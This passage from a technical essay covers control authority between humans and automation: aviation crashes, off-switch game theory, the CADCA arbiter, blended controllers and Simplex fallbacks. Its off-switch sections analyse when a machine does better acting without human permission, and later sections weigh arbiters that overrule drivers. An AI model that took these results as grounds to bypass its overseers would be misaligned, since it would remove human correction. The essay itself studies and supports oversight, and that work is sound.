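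Hard protection is better when the sensors are healthy, and soft protection is better when they are corrupted. As another illustration, suppose P("A"|A) is 0.99, P("U"|U) is 0.95, and drivers who meet resistance break off 85% of dangerous lane changes. Suppose also that a driver who can see the lane pushes through 90% of wrongful blocks. A driver who sees only the machine's data can't tell a wrongful block from a rightful one, and so gives up 85% of the time in both cases.

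| Design | Dangerous lane changes stopped | Safe ones stopped, healthy sensors | Safe ones stopped, corrupted sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard protection | 94% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Soft protection, driver can see the lane | 80% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Soft protection, driver sees only the machine's data | 80% | 0.08% | 42% |

When the sensors work properly, soft protection prevents accidents at a rate 14 percentage points lower than hard protection, with almost no benefit in return. When the sensors are corrupted, it allows most of the safe manoeuvres that hard protection would block, but only if the driver has a view that doesn't depend on those sensors. For a remote operator who has only the machine's data, soft protection causes much of the same harm as hard protection and prevents fewer accidents.

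Aircraft makers have built some limits that pilots can override and others that they can't. Billings contrasts the American F-16 fighter, whose limits the pilot can't exceed, with the Soviet MiG-29, which let the pilot exceed its limits but became steadily harder to handle beyond them. Among airliners, the MD-11 let pilots override its protection by applying more force. Aviation Today describes an MD-90 throttle that gave emergency thrust if the pilot pushed it through a bar, and a guarded switch on the Boeing 777 that gave the pilot direct control.

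A remote operator cannot override the machine by pushing against a stiff wheel. Instead, a command the machine refuses might take effect only if the operator holds a button for two seconds while the screen shows the reason for the refusal. This delay would be acceptable for moving a parked vehicle but not for an emergency stop, which should need no extra effort.

### The two 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).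 All 157 people on board died.

The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down in response to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing's *737 max software updates* explains that MCAS was meant to make the aircraft feel and fly like earlier 737s in a few unusual conditions. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, confirms in a passage quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee that false data from a single sensor activated MCAS in the accidents.

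According to the Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the Lion Air aircraft received a faulty sensor before its previous flight. The crew on that flight had similar trouble, but they reported the defect incompletely and nobody repaired it. Nobody had told pilots about MCAS.

Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that MCAS used a single sensor because the safety analysis had classed it as non-hazardous, and one sensor was acceptable for such a function. In AVweb's *Boeing Confirms 737 MAX Software Changes, Defends Design*, Boeing defended the choice by saying that recovery "can be quickly performed by a trained pilot using established procedures". The design relied on pilots as the safeguard against a false reading and assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that they would react within three seconds. However,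 AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Lion Air crew took longer and did not understand what was happening.

Pilots formally had final control, since they could trim against MCAS and switch off the motor that moved the tail. In practice the machine prevailed, because the sensor kept giving false readings and MCAS activated again after the pilots corrected it. The three-second assumption covered only one mistaken intervention, but the crews faced repeated ones.

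The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim that MCAS could apply as separate safety issues. Boeing's redesigned software addresses all three by comparing both sensors, activating MCAS only once, and letting pilots overpower it with the control column. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* adds that a new alert tells pilots when the sensors disagree. Comparing the sensors makes a false activation less likely. Limiting MCAS to one activation and letting pilots overpower it reduce the damage if a false activation still happens, for example because both sensors are wrong in the same way.

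Chen and Shin (2026), in *Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the MCAS redesign gives priority back to the pilot, who can also be mistaken or malicious. By Boeing's account, though, MCAS existed to adjust how the aircraft handled, not to stop pilots from crashing, so taking away its priority removed little protection. More generally, when designers classify such a function, its modest purpose does not justify a weak sensor if the function can move the whole tail.

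Machine priority was also only part of the cause. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and that removing any one of them might have made the accident less likely or less severe.

### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the copilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. French investigators concluded that the copilot had acted deliberately. The sensors were working, and the autopilot followed his commands.

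This is the hardest case for the view that a human should always prevail. The aircraft, an Airbus A320, already had hard protection, but the protection did not block the steady descent because it stayed well within the permitted speeds and angles. A machine could have prevented the crash only if it could also stop the aircraft from flying into the ground, and if the copilot could not switch that function off. Atkins studied an override for two aircraft cases, one of which was collision with terrain.

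Such an override would rely on the aircraft's position and a map of the ground, and both can be wrong. The simulator pilots who recognised a false terrain alarm landed, but a system they could not override would have forced them to climb. A needless climb is inconvenient, but with enough fuel it is much safer than the needless dives that MCAS commanded. The case for letting a machine overrule a pilot is therefore stronger when a mistake by the machine would do almost no harm.

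An operator with valid credentials, or an intruder who has stolen them, can have unchecked power over an unmanned vehicle. Requiring a second person's approval would guard against both for commands that can wait. For commands that can't, the vehicle needs to be able to refuse them itself, for example with brakes that respond to a short-range scanner whatever the control room orders.

### The Watchkeeper drone

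The British Army lost a Watchkeeper surveillance drone in 2018. Its crew reportedly cut the engine during an automatic go-around, in which the aircraft abandons a landing and climbs away to try again. If that account is right, the crew overrode the machine when continuing the go-around would have been safer.

Cutting the engine is a sensible way to stop an aircraft that is rolling along the ground. Cutting it a few metres up removes the power the aircraft needs to climb and leaves almost no height in which to glide. A remote crew may have to rely on sensors and a video link to tell whether the aircraft has left the ground, and therefore whether the command could cause a crash.

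Hard protection against cutting the engine in flight might have saved this drone. But the software would have had to detect that the drone was airborne, and a false reading could have kept the engine running on the ground. Crews also need to be able to cut the engine if a drone is flying towards people. Soft protection therefore seems better. The system could require a second, deliberate command and display "Aircraft climbing, engine needed", though at low height even a one-second pause might be too long.

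Giving the human priority would have helped the 737 MAX crews, but it failed on the Germanwings flight and, by the reported account, with the Watchkeeper. Chen and Shin conclude from the two airliner cases that no fixed priority is safe, and propose software, CADCA, that chooses between conflicting commands case by case.

### When it pays a machine to defer

Game theory offers a way to work out when the machine should give way. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, although it is unsure what that is. The robot moves first and has three options:

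- It can take an action *a* at once and bypass the human.
- It can propose the action and wait, which they write *w*(*a*). The human then allows it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off.

The action is worth *U* to the human, which may be positive or negative, and being switched off is worth 0. If *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and E is the average over what the robot considers possible, the benefit of waiting is:

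Δ = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Δ is the value of letting the human decide minus the best the robot can do alone. Suppose the yard vehicle's software estimates a 90% chance that the next move is worth 10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Moving at once is worth 4 on average (9 − 5). Waiting for a human who allows every good move and stops every bad one is worth 9, so Δ is 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative with a perfectly rational human, and that it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

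The result changes if the human makes mistakes. If the operator is right 80% of the time, about good and bad moves alike, waiting is worth 6.2 and is still better than moving at once. At 60%, waiting is worth 3.4 and moving at once is better. The break-even point is about 64%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), adds that a robot with too much uncertainty asks so often that it is of little use.

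The yard operator with the false map corresponds to a special case of the model, in which the human's decision has no connection with whether the action is good. Waiting is then never better than the robot's best choice alone, because the human's answer provides no information about the action. An operator who approves a fraction *p* of moves regardless of the danger makes waiting worth 4*p*, which can't exceed 4.

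### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows the true value of the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove that assumption, so that each side may see something the other does not. In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

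| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where the average is +2. Refusing yields 0 and the two versions are equally likely, so the overall average is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The payoffs for the four combinations are then +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 1.75. So even a perfectly rational person who shares the machine's goals can be better off if the machine sometimes acts without permission.

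When one side has all the relevant information the other has, it can make every decision, even if it does not know the whole truth. When each side has relevant information the other lacks, Garber and colleagues find that better information can have surprising effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the person first sees only whether the version begins with 1 or 2, and the assistant does best by always asking. When the person can see the full version number, the best average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant must ask less often to achieve it. A better display may therefore improve results while reducing the number of decisions the operator makes.

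Communication similarly affects how much the machine defers to the human. If the machine can send the human everything it has observed, at least one of the best plans has it always defer. But letting it send only slightly more information than before can make it defer less. This is another reason to send operators the evidence behind an alarm rather than one more warning light.

The yard vehicle fits this version of the game. Suppose its laser scanner shows whether the path is clear, and the operator's camera shows whether the vehicle is in the right lane. Each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the other. Moving is worth 1 if both hold and −20 otherwise, and standing still is worth 0. If either party had to decide with only one of the two facts, its best choice would be never to move the vehicle. If the vehicle requests a move only when its path is clear, and the operator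 approves only when the lane is right, the average payoff is 0.81. Under this rule, either party can stop the vehicle. An aircraft in flight could not use the rule because it cannot stand still.

Garber and colleagues assume that the human and the machine both know how their observations relate to the truth, and corrupted data breaks that assumption. If mud on the scanner makes every path look clear, the vehicle asks to proceed every time, and the operator still takes each request as evidence that the path is clear. The average payoff falls from 0.81 to −0.99, which is worse than never moving. Requiring both parties to agree protects people only while each party's sensor provides some accurate information.

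## Can software judge, moment by moment, whose command to obey?

In simulation, software can judge well whose command to obey as long as most of its data is correct. The clearest demonstration is CADCA (Context-Aware Detection and resolution of Control Anomalies), which Chen and Shin proposed as an alternative to fixed priority. This program chooses whether the driver's command or the automated driving system's command reaches a car's steering and brakes.

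CADCA uses three kinds of data: the car's readings of its own motion, its radar and camera measurements of nearby cars, and optional radio messages in which those cars report their location, speed, acceleration, heading and rate of turn. It treats all of this data as possibly false.

### Small checks and local views

CADCA sorts the data into small, overlapping groups, each linked by a physical relation. For one car ahead there are six checks:

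- The distance between two reported locations, divided by the time between them, should equal the reported speed.
- The change in speed should match the reported acceleration.
- The change in heading should match the rate of turn.
- The car should move in the direction of its reported heading.
- All five reported values together should predict the next location.
- The distance between the two cars' reported locations should equal the distance that radar measures.

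If a group fails its check, at least one value in it must be false. Chen and Shin write this as Σ *I*(*z*) ≥ 1, where *I*(*z*) is 1 if the value *z* is false and 0 if true. Because each value belongs to several groups, the pattern of failures helps show which value is wrong. A passed check is weaker evidence, because two false values can agree.

Several explanations may fit the same failures, and finding all of them would take too much computing. CADCA therefore uses six quick algorithms. The first lists the suspect values, and each of the other five looks for one kind of explanation: the fewest false values, the fewest cars with false data, errors only in other cars' data, errors only in the car's own data, or errors in both.

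For each explanation, CADCA builds a "local view", a possible picture of the traffic around the car. It replaces the suspect values with values calculated from the remaining data. If there is too little good data, it uses the last values it judged correct.

### The three rules

CADCA then tests each command in each local view. It predicts every car's path, treats the cars as circles, and calculates the time until two circles touch. A command is risky if this time to collision is no longer than

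*T* = max(4.5 s, *T*ᵤ + 2.6 s)

Here *T*ᵤ is the time the car needs to avoid the collision by changing speed, and 2.6 seconds is a driver's reaction time in an emergency. The minimum of 4.5 seconds leaves enough time to change control smoothly. Three rules then settle the conflict:

1. If both commands are safe in every view, CADCA carries out the driver's.
2. If only one command is risky in any view, it carries out the other.
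3. If both are risky, it carries out the one with the longer time to collision in the likeliest view.

CADCA finds the most likely view by keeping a record of how often each car's data has looked false, giving recent cases more weight. If the record is 0.6 for the car ahead and 0.1 for the driver's own car, a view in which only the car ahead has false data scores 0.6, and one in which only the driver's own car has false data scores 0.1.

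### A worked case

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, 30 metres behind another car. The car ahead is travelling at 12 metres a second but reports 20, and heavy rain has blocked the radar. The driver wants to hold the present speed, while the automated system commands braking at 2 metres per second squared.

The reported location changes by 1.2 metres every tenth of a second, which implies 12 metres a second and contradicts the reported speed. The check comparing location with speed fails, as does the check using all five values. Both checks use location and speed, so an error in either could explain the failures. CADCA therefore needs two local views. For simplicity, the gap is 30 metres in both.

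| Command | View A: the speed report is false, and the car ahead is doing 12 m/s | View B: the location reports are false, and the car ahead is doing 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: hold 20 m/s | Collision in 3.75 s | No collision |
| Automation: brake at 2 m/s² | No collision; the gap shrinks by 16 m, then grows | No collision |

If the car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, *T*ᵤ in view A is 1 second and the threshold is 4.5 seconds. The driver's command is therefore risky in one view, while the automation's command is risky in neither, so the car brakes under the second rule. If the driver had wanted to brake and the automation to hold speed, the car would have obeyed the driver by the same calculation.

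If the gap were only 12 metres, both commands would be risky in view A. Holding speed would cause a collision in 1.5 seconds and gentle braking would cause one in 2 seconds, so CADCA would brake gently if view A were more likely. But CADCA can't use its record to rank the two views, because the false data comes from the same car in both. Full braking would avoid the collision, but neither party has commanded it, and CADCA only chooses between the commands it receives.

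The second rule also ignores probability. CADCA would overrule the driver in the 30-metre case even if view A were very unlikely. That is reasonable when the alternative to the driver's command is gentle braking on an empty road, but less so when the alternative is also dangerous in a way CADCA does not model.

### How well it worked in simulation

Chen and Shin ran more than 15,700 simulated cases, each with one to five other cars nearby and at least one command that would have led to a collision. They measured how often CADCA stopped a dangerous command and how often it wrongly blocked a safe one. For comparison, they built RA-BSM, which is based on an earlier method that predicts collisions from sensors and radio messages.

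| False data | Dangerous commands stopped: rear-end | Lane change | Side collision | Intersection | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value: another car's speed | Over 98% | At least 92.86% | Over 98% | Over 98% | None |
| Another car's whole message, with values that agree | Over 92% | 42–64% | Over 92% | 42–64% | Slightly more |
| Another car's message and the car's own sensors | 90.43–98.33% | 50–94.44% | 95.12–100% | 100% | Up to 10.53% |

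RA-BSM stopped at most 55.15% of dangerous commands when one value was false. When a whole message was false, it was more than 40 percentage points behind CADCA in the lane-change and intersection cases. CADCA also had its weakest results in these cases, because a false message whose values are consistent with each other doesn't show how the other car is really turning.

The paper's headline figure is a 98% success rate in rear-end collisions. Shin's talk abstract on the NDSS Symposium website uses it for "the most common scenarios", which is too broad. Even for rear-end collisions, success fell to about 90% in the hardest setting.

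CADCA stopped every dangerous command in the side-collision cases when the car's radar and camera detected only a tenth of objects, but it also blocked 10.53% of safe commands. RA-BSM blocked no commands in those cases, safe or dangerous. A driver would probably accept CADCA's rate of false refusals in very bad visibility, but not on an ordinary trip.

Some of these percentages may come from only a few cases. In the hardest lane-change tests, every success rate is a multiple of one-eighteenth, which suggests as few as 18 dangerous commands per setting. In those tests, CADCA also did better when the sensors detected 10% of objects (72–94%) than when they detected 90% (50–67%), which is hard to explain except by the choice of cases. In a few settings, RA-BSM did as well as CADCA.

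### Is it better than a fixed priority?

Chen and Shin compare CADCA with another risk calculator, but not with a car that always follows the driver or always follows the automation. Their results therefore don't show how much it helps to choose case by case.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), by Chen, Xiao and colleagues, provides some evidence on fixed priority. They simulated OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program used in real cars, with false camera-based estimates of the distance to the car ahead, the curve of the road, or both. Automatic braking had the highest priority, followed by a simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds, and then a check that blocked extreme commands.

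When both estimates were false, the driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents. Adding the command check and automatic braking lowered that to 50–51.67%. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to braking overriding the driver's steering, but this can't be the full explanation, because the driver and the command check without automatic braking prevented only 38.33%. The safety measures clearly interfered with one another, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of priority.

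The source of the data made a larger difference. When only the distance was false, automatic braking prevented every accident if it used an independent sensor, but 19.17% of accidents if it used the corrupted distance. An independent distance sensor may therefore be a better first purchase than a more sophisticated arbiter.

CADCA deliberately does without one because Chen and Shin wanted to avoid the cost of extra hardware. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, explains that a separate checker is effective only if its constraints are valid, it responds in time, and its failure modes are sufficiently independent. CADCA easily responds in time, averaging 33.3 milliseconds with 50 vehicles on a 2016 laptop. It is weaker on independence because it uses the same sensors and messages as the automated driver.

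### People and coordinated errors

In the CADCA tests, a program issued commands in place of a human driver, so we don't know how a real driver would react to a refusal. In the driving-simulator experiments described earlier, people disliked protection that blocked their lane changes, even when the machine made no mistakes. A driver whose braking has no effect might press harder or start steering, and CADCA would then have to judge a new command from a frightened person. Chen and Shin also did not test CADCA on a real vehicle, because they considered it too dangerous.

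CADCA also tests the driver's command without treating it as evidence about the road. Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian the sensors have missed, with another car close behind. Braking risks a rear-end collision, while holding speed looks safe in every view, so the second rule would keep the car moving towards the pedestrian. The tests covered only collisions between vehicles. An arbiter could reduce this danger by treating sudden braking as a sign that something may be in the way, and adding a local view that includes an obstacle the sensors have missed.

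Because of its design, CADCA cannot detect false data that agrees across several vehicles. Chen and Shin regard such coordination as unrealistic for an attacker, who would need to control many sensors at once. But an ordinary common-cause failure can also produce matching errors. If interference gradually shifts every vehicle's satellite position in a container yard by the same 30 metres, the reported distances between vehicles, their speeds and their headings all stay correct, so every check would pass. CADCA might still prevent the vehicles from hitting one another, but it would not detect that one of them was in a lane where people walk.

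### Other ways to share control

Most research on checking commands at run time does not consider deliberately falsified sensor data, as *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) points out. One exception is RAIL, which Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested in simulation. RAIL mixes commands instead of choosing between them:

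*u* = (1 − *α*)*a* + *αã*

The automated driver's command is *a*, and *ã* is a more cautious version, for example with a speed limit or extra braking. As the estimated risk rises, *α* increases and gives the cautious version more influence. A human can overrule the result at any time.

The risk score combines three signs of trouble, each rated *r* from 0 to 1: the car is not following its intended curve, a collision looks close, and the lidar readings look abnormal.

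Risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3*r*₁)(1 − 0.4*r*₂)(1 − 0.3*r*₃)

RAIL steps in when the score exceeds 0.3. When the lidar data contained a false obstacle, RAIL completed 80% of trips. Of the attacked trips, 11% ended in a crash or off the road, and a human had to take over in 3%. The best earlier method completed 77%, crashed or left the road in 20%, and needed a human to take over in 17%. RAIL did less well against false steering and acceleration commands, completing 68% of trips and needing a human to take over in 37%.

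This score detects a false obstacle more easily than a hidden one, because a false obstacle makes the lidar readings look abnormal and a collision look close. If abnormality and collision risk are both rated 0.9, the score is about 0.53. An error that hides a real obstacle makes a collision look distant. Even if the lidar readings look as abnormal as possible, they add only 0.3 by themselves, which does not exceed the threshold. Wasif and colleagues did not report a test with hidden obstacles.

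Blending, unlike choosing, can also turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. If one command steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their average steers straight into it. Blending therefore suits commands that differ in strength, such as light and heavy braking, better than commands that differ in direction.

Automation can also corrupt the arbiter that regulates it. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) studies software that adds its own commands to a pilot's and limits this assistance to keep the pilot's workload within a suitable range. Earlier versions calculated the range from the aircraft's actual motion, so faulty assistance shifted the range by changing the motion, and the arbiter kept allowing it.

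Their remedy is to simulate how the aircraft would move with the pilot alone and set the limits from that. Switching the assistance off always satisfies the limits, so the arbiter always has a permitted option. In an F-16 simulation, four kinds of faulty assistance raised the pilot's tracking error by 8–77% without the arbiter. With it, the error stayed within 14% of what the pilot achieved alone. The arbiter also limited good assistance, which reduced the error by 12.9% instead of 30.2%.

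This method is useful when the automation is faulty and the human is reliable. Uzun and Yildiz assumed a well-trained pilot and did not simulate false sensor readings. The yard operator has a false map, so the "human alone" is a poor standard to return to in that case.

Some arbiters decide according to how capable or attentive each party is. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) gives a rule under which a human should take over from the machine when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of switching divided by *p*, the probability that the takeover succeeds. If the switching cost is 2 units, the benefit must exceed about 2.2 with an attentive operator (*p* = 0.9) but 10 with an inattentive one (*p* = 0.2). The calculation starts from the system's state, so a false altitude or position would distort both sides of the comparison.

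*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) bases a robot's authority on its confidence in what the human wants and in its own ability to do it. This helps when the robot is unsure, but plausible false data may make it confident and wrong.

A machine that can stop may not need an instant decision. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) simulates a driverless car that mistakes a smoking manhole cover for an obstacle. The car stopped after 6 seconds, a remote operator approved a path through the smoke at 61 seconds, and the car resumed automated driving at 78 seconds. This was far slower than CADCA, but the operator had time to look at the scene.

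Some related software has been tested outside simulation. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a safety filter on an F-16 research jet that blends the operator's commands with safe ones, leaving the operator partial control. Software that limits a human's commands can therefore be tested on real vehicles, at least on a specially equipped aircraft, but such tests would not by themselves show how an arbiter performs when its data is false.

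### Who oversees the arbiter?

An arbiter that can refuse both the driver and the automation holds final control authority itself. Chen and Shin propose to protect CADCA by isolating it from the car's outside connections and by using digital signatures and memory checks to detect tampering. These measures protect the program's code, but they don't help when an intact program draws the wrong conclusion from false data.

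*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements for a more cautious kind of system, one that automatically pulls a fighter aircraft up before it hits the ground. The pilot must be able to interrupt the manoeuvre and switch the system off. The system must tell the pilot when it starts and stops a manoeuvre, record each one, and not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed.

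CADCA does the opposite of the last requirement and keeps arbitrating with suspect data. Having the software stand down suits a pilot in clear weather better than a remote operator whose screen shows the same false data.

Giving the driver an off switch for the arbiter creates another conflict. CADCA is meant partly to stop malicious drivers, who would switch it off, but without a switch an honest driver could not overrule it when it is wrong. One compromise is to let the driver reject a single decision but require a second person to disable the arbiter altogether, although this would still allow one malicious command.

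For a yard vehicle, the conflict is easier to resolve because stopping is usually safe. A worker's stop button can bypass the arbiter, leaving it to judge only commands that start or continue movement. If the arbiter is wrong, it may delay a container or fail to prevent a collision, but it can't cancel the worker's stop.

Oversight also has to cover the people who set the rules. Someone chose CADCA's 4.5-second threshold and decided that a risk in any one view is enough to overrule the driver. Changing either rule would shift authority between human and machine in every vehicle at once, so someone other than the engineer making the change should have to approve it. That review is possible if the system keeps records. Wasif and colleagues designed RAIL to log the cautious adjustment it selected, how much influence the adjustment had, and the scores behind the choice. A reviewer could compare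 such logs with independent camera footage to find wrongful refusals, including those that did not end in an accident.

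## What should the system do when neither human nor machine has a reliable picture?

The system should pass final control to a fallback that engineers designed and tested beforehand and that needs as little of the doubtful data as possible. The fallback then overrides both the human and the main software. For the yard vehicle, it could be a small program that only applies the brakes. That program doesn't use the vehicle's position, so a 30-metre position error can't affect it.

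If the operator and the software both rely on the same false position, a fallback that the designers chose in advance is probably the best option available. Billings objected to fixed limits in aircraft because designers set them long beforehand, without seeing the situation. His objection depends on the pilot having a better view than the designers had, and in this case neither the operator nor the software does.

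### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has a complex controller that performs well but is too complicated to prove safe, and a simple controller that does less but that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the simple controller when necessary. According to Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis Sha supervised, the combination has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

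In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing first developed for the 747 and that have been in service for more than 25 years. The newer, more sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary one can handle. The complex part can also be a person. Nobody can verify what a patient in pain will do with the button on a morphine pump, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

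Run-time assurance software checks commands while a system is running and replaces unsafe ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a May 2016 case in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the F-16 fell from more than 5,000 metres to less than 2,500 in under ten seconds. The automatic ground-collision system levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 1,000 metres above the ground.

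### When the monitor must switch

A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller while the system's state is still recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on.

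The switching test in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) predicts the state the simple controller would start from if the complex controller ran for one more control interval. Let *R* be the set of recoverable states, *x* the current state, *u* the proposed command and *f*(*x*, *u*) the state one interval later. The monitor accepts *u* if *f*(*x*, *u*) is in *R*, and otherwise switches to the simple controller.

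If the system starts in *R*, every accepted command leaves it in *R*, so the simple controller can still recover the system when the monitor rejects a command. This argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so designers can apply it to a neural network or a human. The simple controller does need enough power to undo what the complex one has done, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) makes an explicit requirement.

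*R* is easy to calculate for a vehicle whose simple controller only brakes. A vehicle at speed *v* that takes *t* seconds to start braking and then slows at a rate *a* can stop within a distance *d* if

*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Suppose the yard vehicle is driving at 20 kilometres an hour towards an area where people walk. If it takes half a second to start braking and then slows at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 10.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle covers about 0.6 metres between checks, so the monitor can leave the main software in control until about 11.1 metres remain.

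### How a false position breaks the guarantee

The argument depends on the monitor having the vehicle's true state. If the reported position is 30 metres behind the true one, the monitor applies a correct rule to the wrong distance. The vehicle stops 30 metres inside the walking area while the display shows it at the edge, even though the simple controller has worked exactly as its engineers verified.

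*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Physical AI* warns that a shared sensing failure can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback. If an F-16's inertial navigation failed, its ground-collision avoidance system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, which separate integrity checks are there to prevent.

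Al-Eryani works out how much of the data can be false before the guarantee fails. The study is about load-balancing software for a mobile-phone network, but it uses linear equations like those for the yard vehicle. With noise-free measurements, a monitor that overrides the main controller only when the system gets too close to the edge of *R* can guarantee safety despite *q* false channels, if the system passes a weaker form of the removal test for secure state estimation. After any 2*q* channels are removed, the remaining data has to show only whether the system is safe, not its whole state.

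In a simulated network of six cells, this weaker requirement raised the tolerable number of false channels from one to either two or three under some definitions of safety, but made no difference under others. Similarly, the yard vehicle's monitor only has to detect whether the vehicle is about to reach people, not where it is in the terminal. A detector that reads a marker fixed at the entrance to the walking area could help it do that without satellites.

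Separate sensors can restore more of the guarantee. If the sensors that an outsider can't influence are enough to settle the safety question on their own, it doesn't matter how many of the others are false. Al-Eryani's network needed three trusted counters for this. Their placement also mattered, since two counters in neighbouring cells protected the network better than two placed far apart.

The monitor can also widen its margins by tracking every state that might explain the readings, instead of one best estimate, and switching if any of them is too close to the edge of the safe region. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) derives conditions for keeping all the plausible states safe. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) describes an algorithm whose set of possible states always includes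 the true state of a linear system, even if only one sensor is sound. But when more than half the sensors are false, it is hard to keep that set small, and if it includes almost every state, the monitor will switch constantly.

Al-Eryani compared several monitors in a noise-free simulation. One switched as soon as the readings became ambiguous, at step 5. Another, which tracked every plausible state, switched at step 13 and still kept the system safe. A monitor that relied on a single, wrong explanation never switched, and the system left its safe range. With noisy measurements, tracking every plausible state gives a weaker guarantee, because the monitor may occasionally rule out the true state.

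### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

A fail-safe system stops its task after a failure and goes to a safe state, where it can remain without causing harm. A fail-degraded system continues with a smaller task or at lower performance. A fail-operational system continues to do its full job, usually because a duplicate replaces the failed part.

The same vehicle can respond differently to different faults. The baseline policy in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), a design study for driverless vehicles, lets a vehicle keep driving in a degraded mode after a camera, lidar or radar fails. After a steering or braking failure, or if network delay becomes excessive, it may only manoeuvre to a safe stop. The study requires less ability to locate the vehicle for stopping than for driving. It sets the required localization capability at 0.90 for normal driving,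 0.80 for degraded driving and 0.60 for the safe stop, but requires 1.00 for the fallback functions in all three.

Driving in a degraded mode is reasonable when one camera has stopped sending data and the rest work, but it may be no safer than normal driving if several sensors could be giving false readings and nobody knows which. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act physically, recommends explicit limits for each degraded mode, such as a lower speed, a smaller workspace or a ban on tasks that need the failed sensor.

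### What counts as a safe state

A stationary machine is not always a safe one:

| System | If it simply stops | Safe state | What the fallback still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container crane | The load may swing | Stationary, with the load secure | Brakes that hold without power |
| Driverless car | Traffic may hit it | Stationary outside the traffic lane | Steering, brakes and a clear way out of the lane |
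| Ship | Wind and current keep moving it | At anchor or holding position, clear of traffic | An anchorage, or engines and a way to measure drift |
| Fixed-wing drone | It can't stay in the air | Circling in clear airspace until it can land | Power, attitude control and enough fuel |
| Four-legged robot | It may fall over | Resting on the ground | Balance control while it lowers itself |
| Nuclear reactor | The fuel keeps producing heat | Shut down, with continued cooling | A coolant supply and somewhere for the heat to go |

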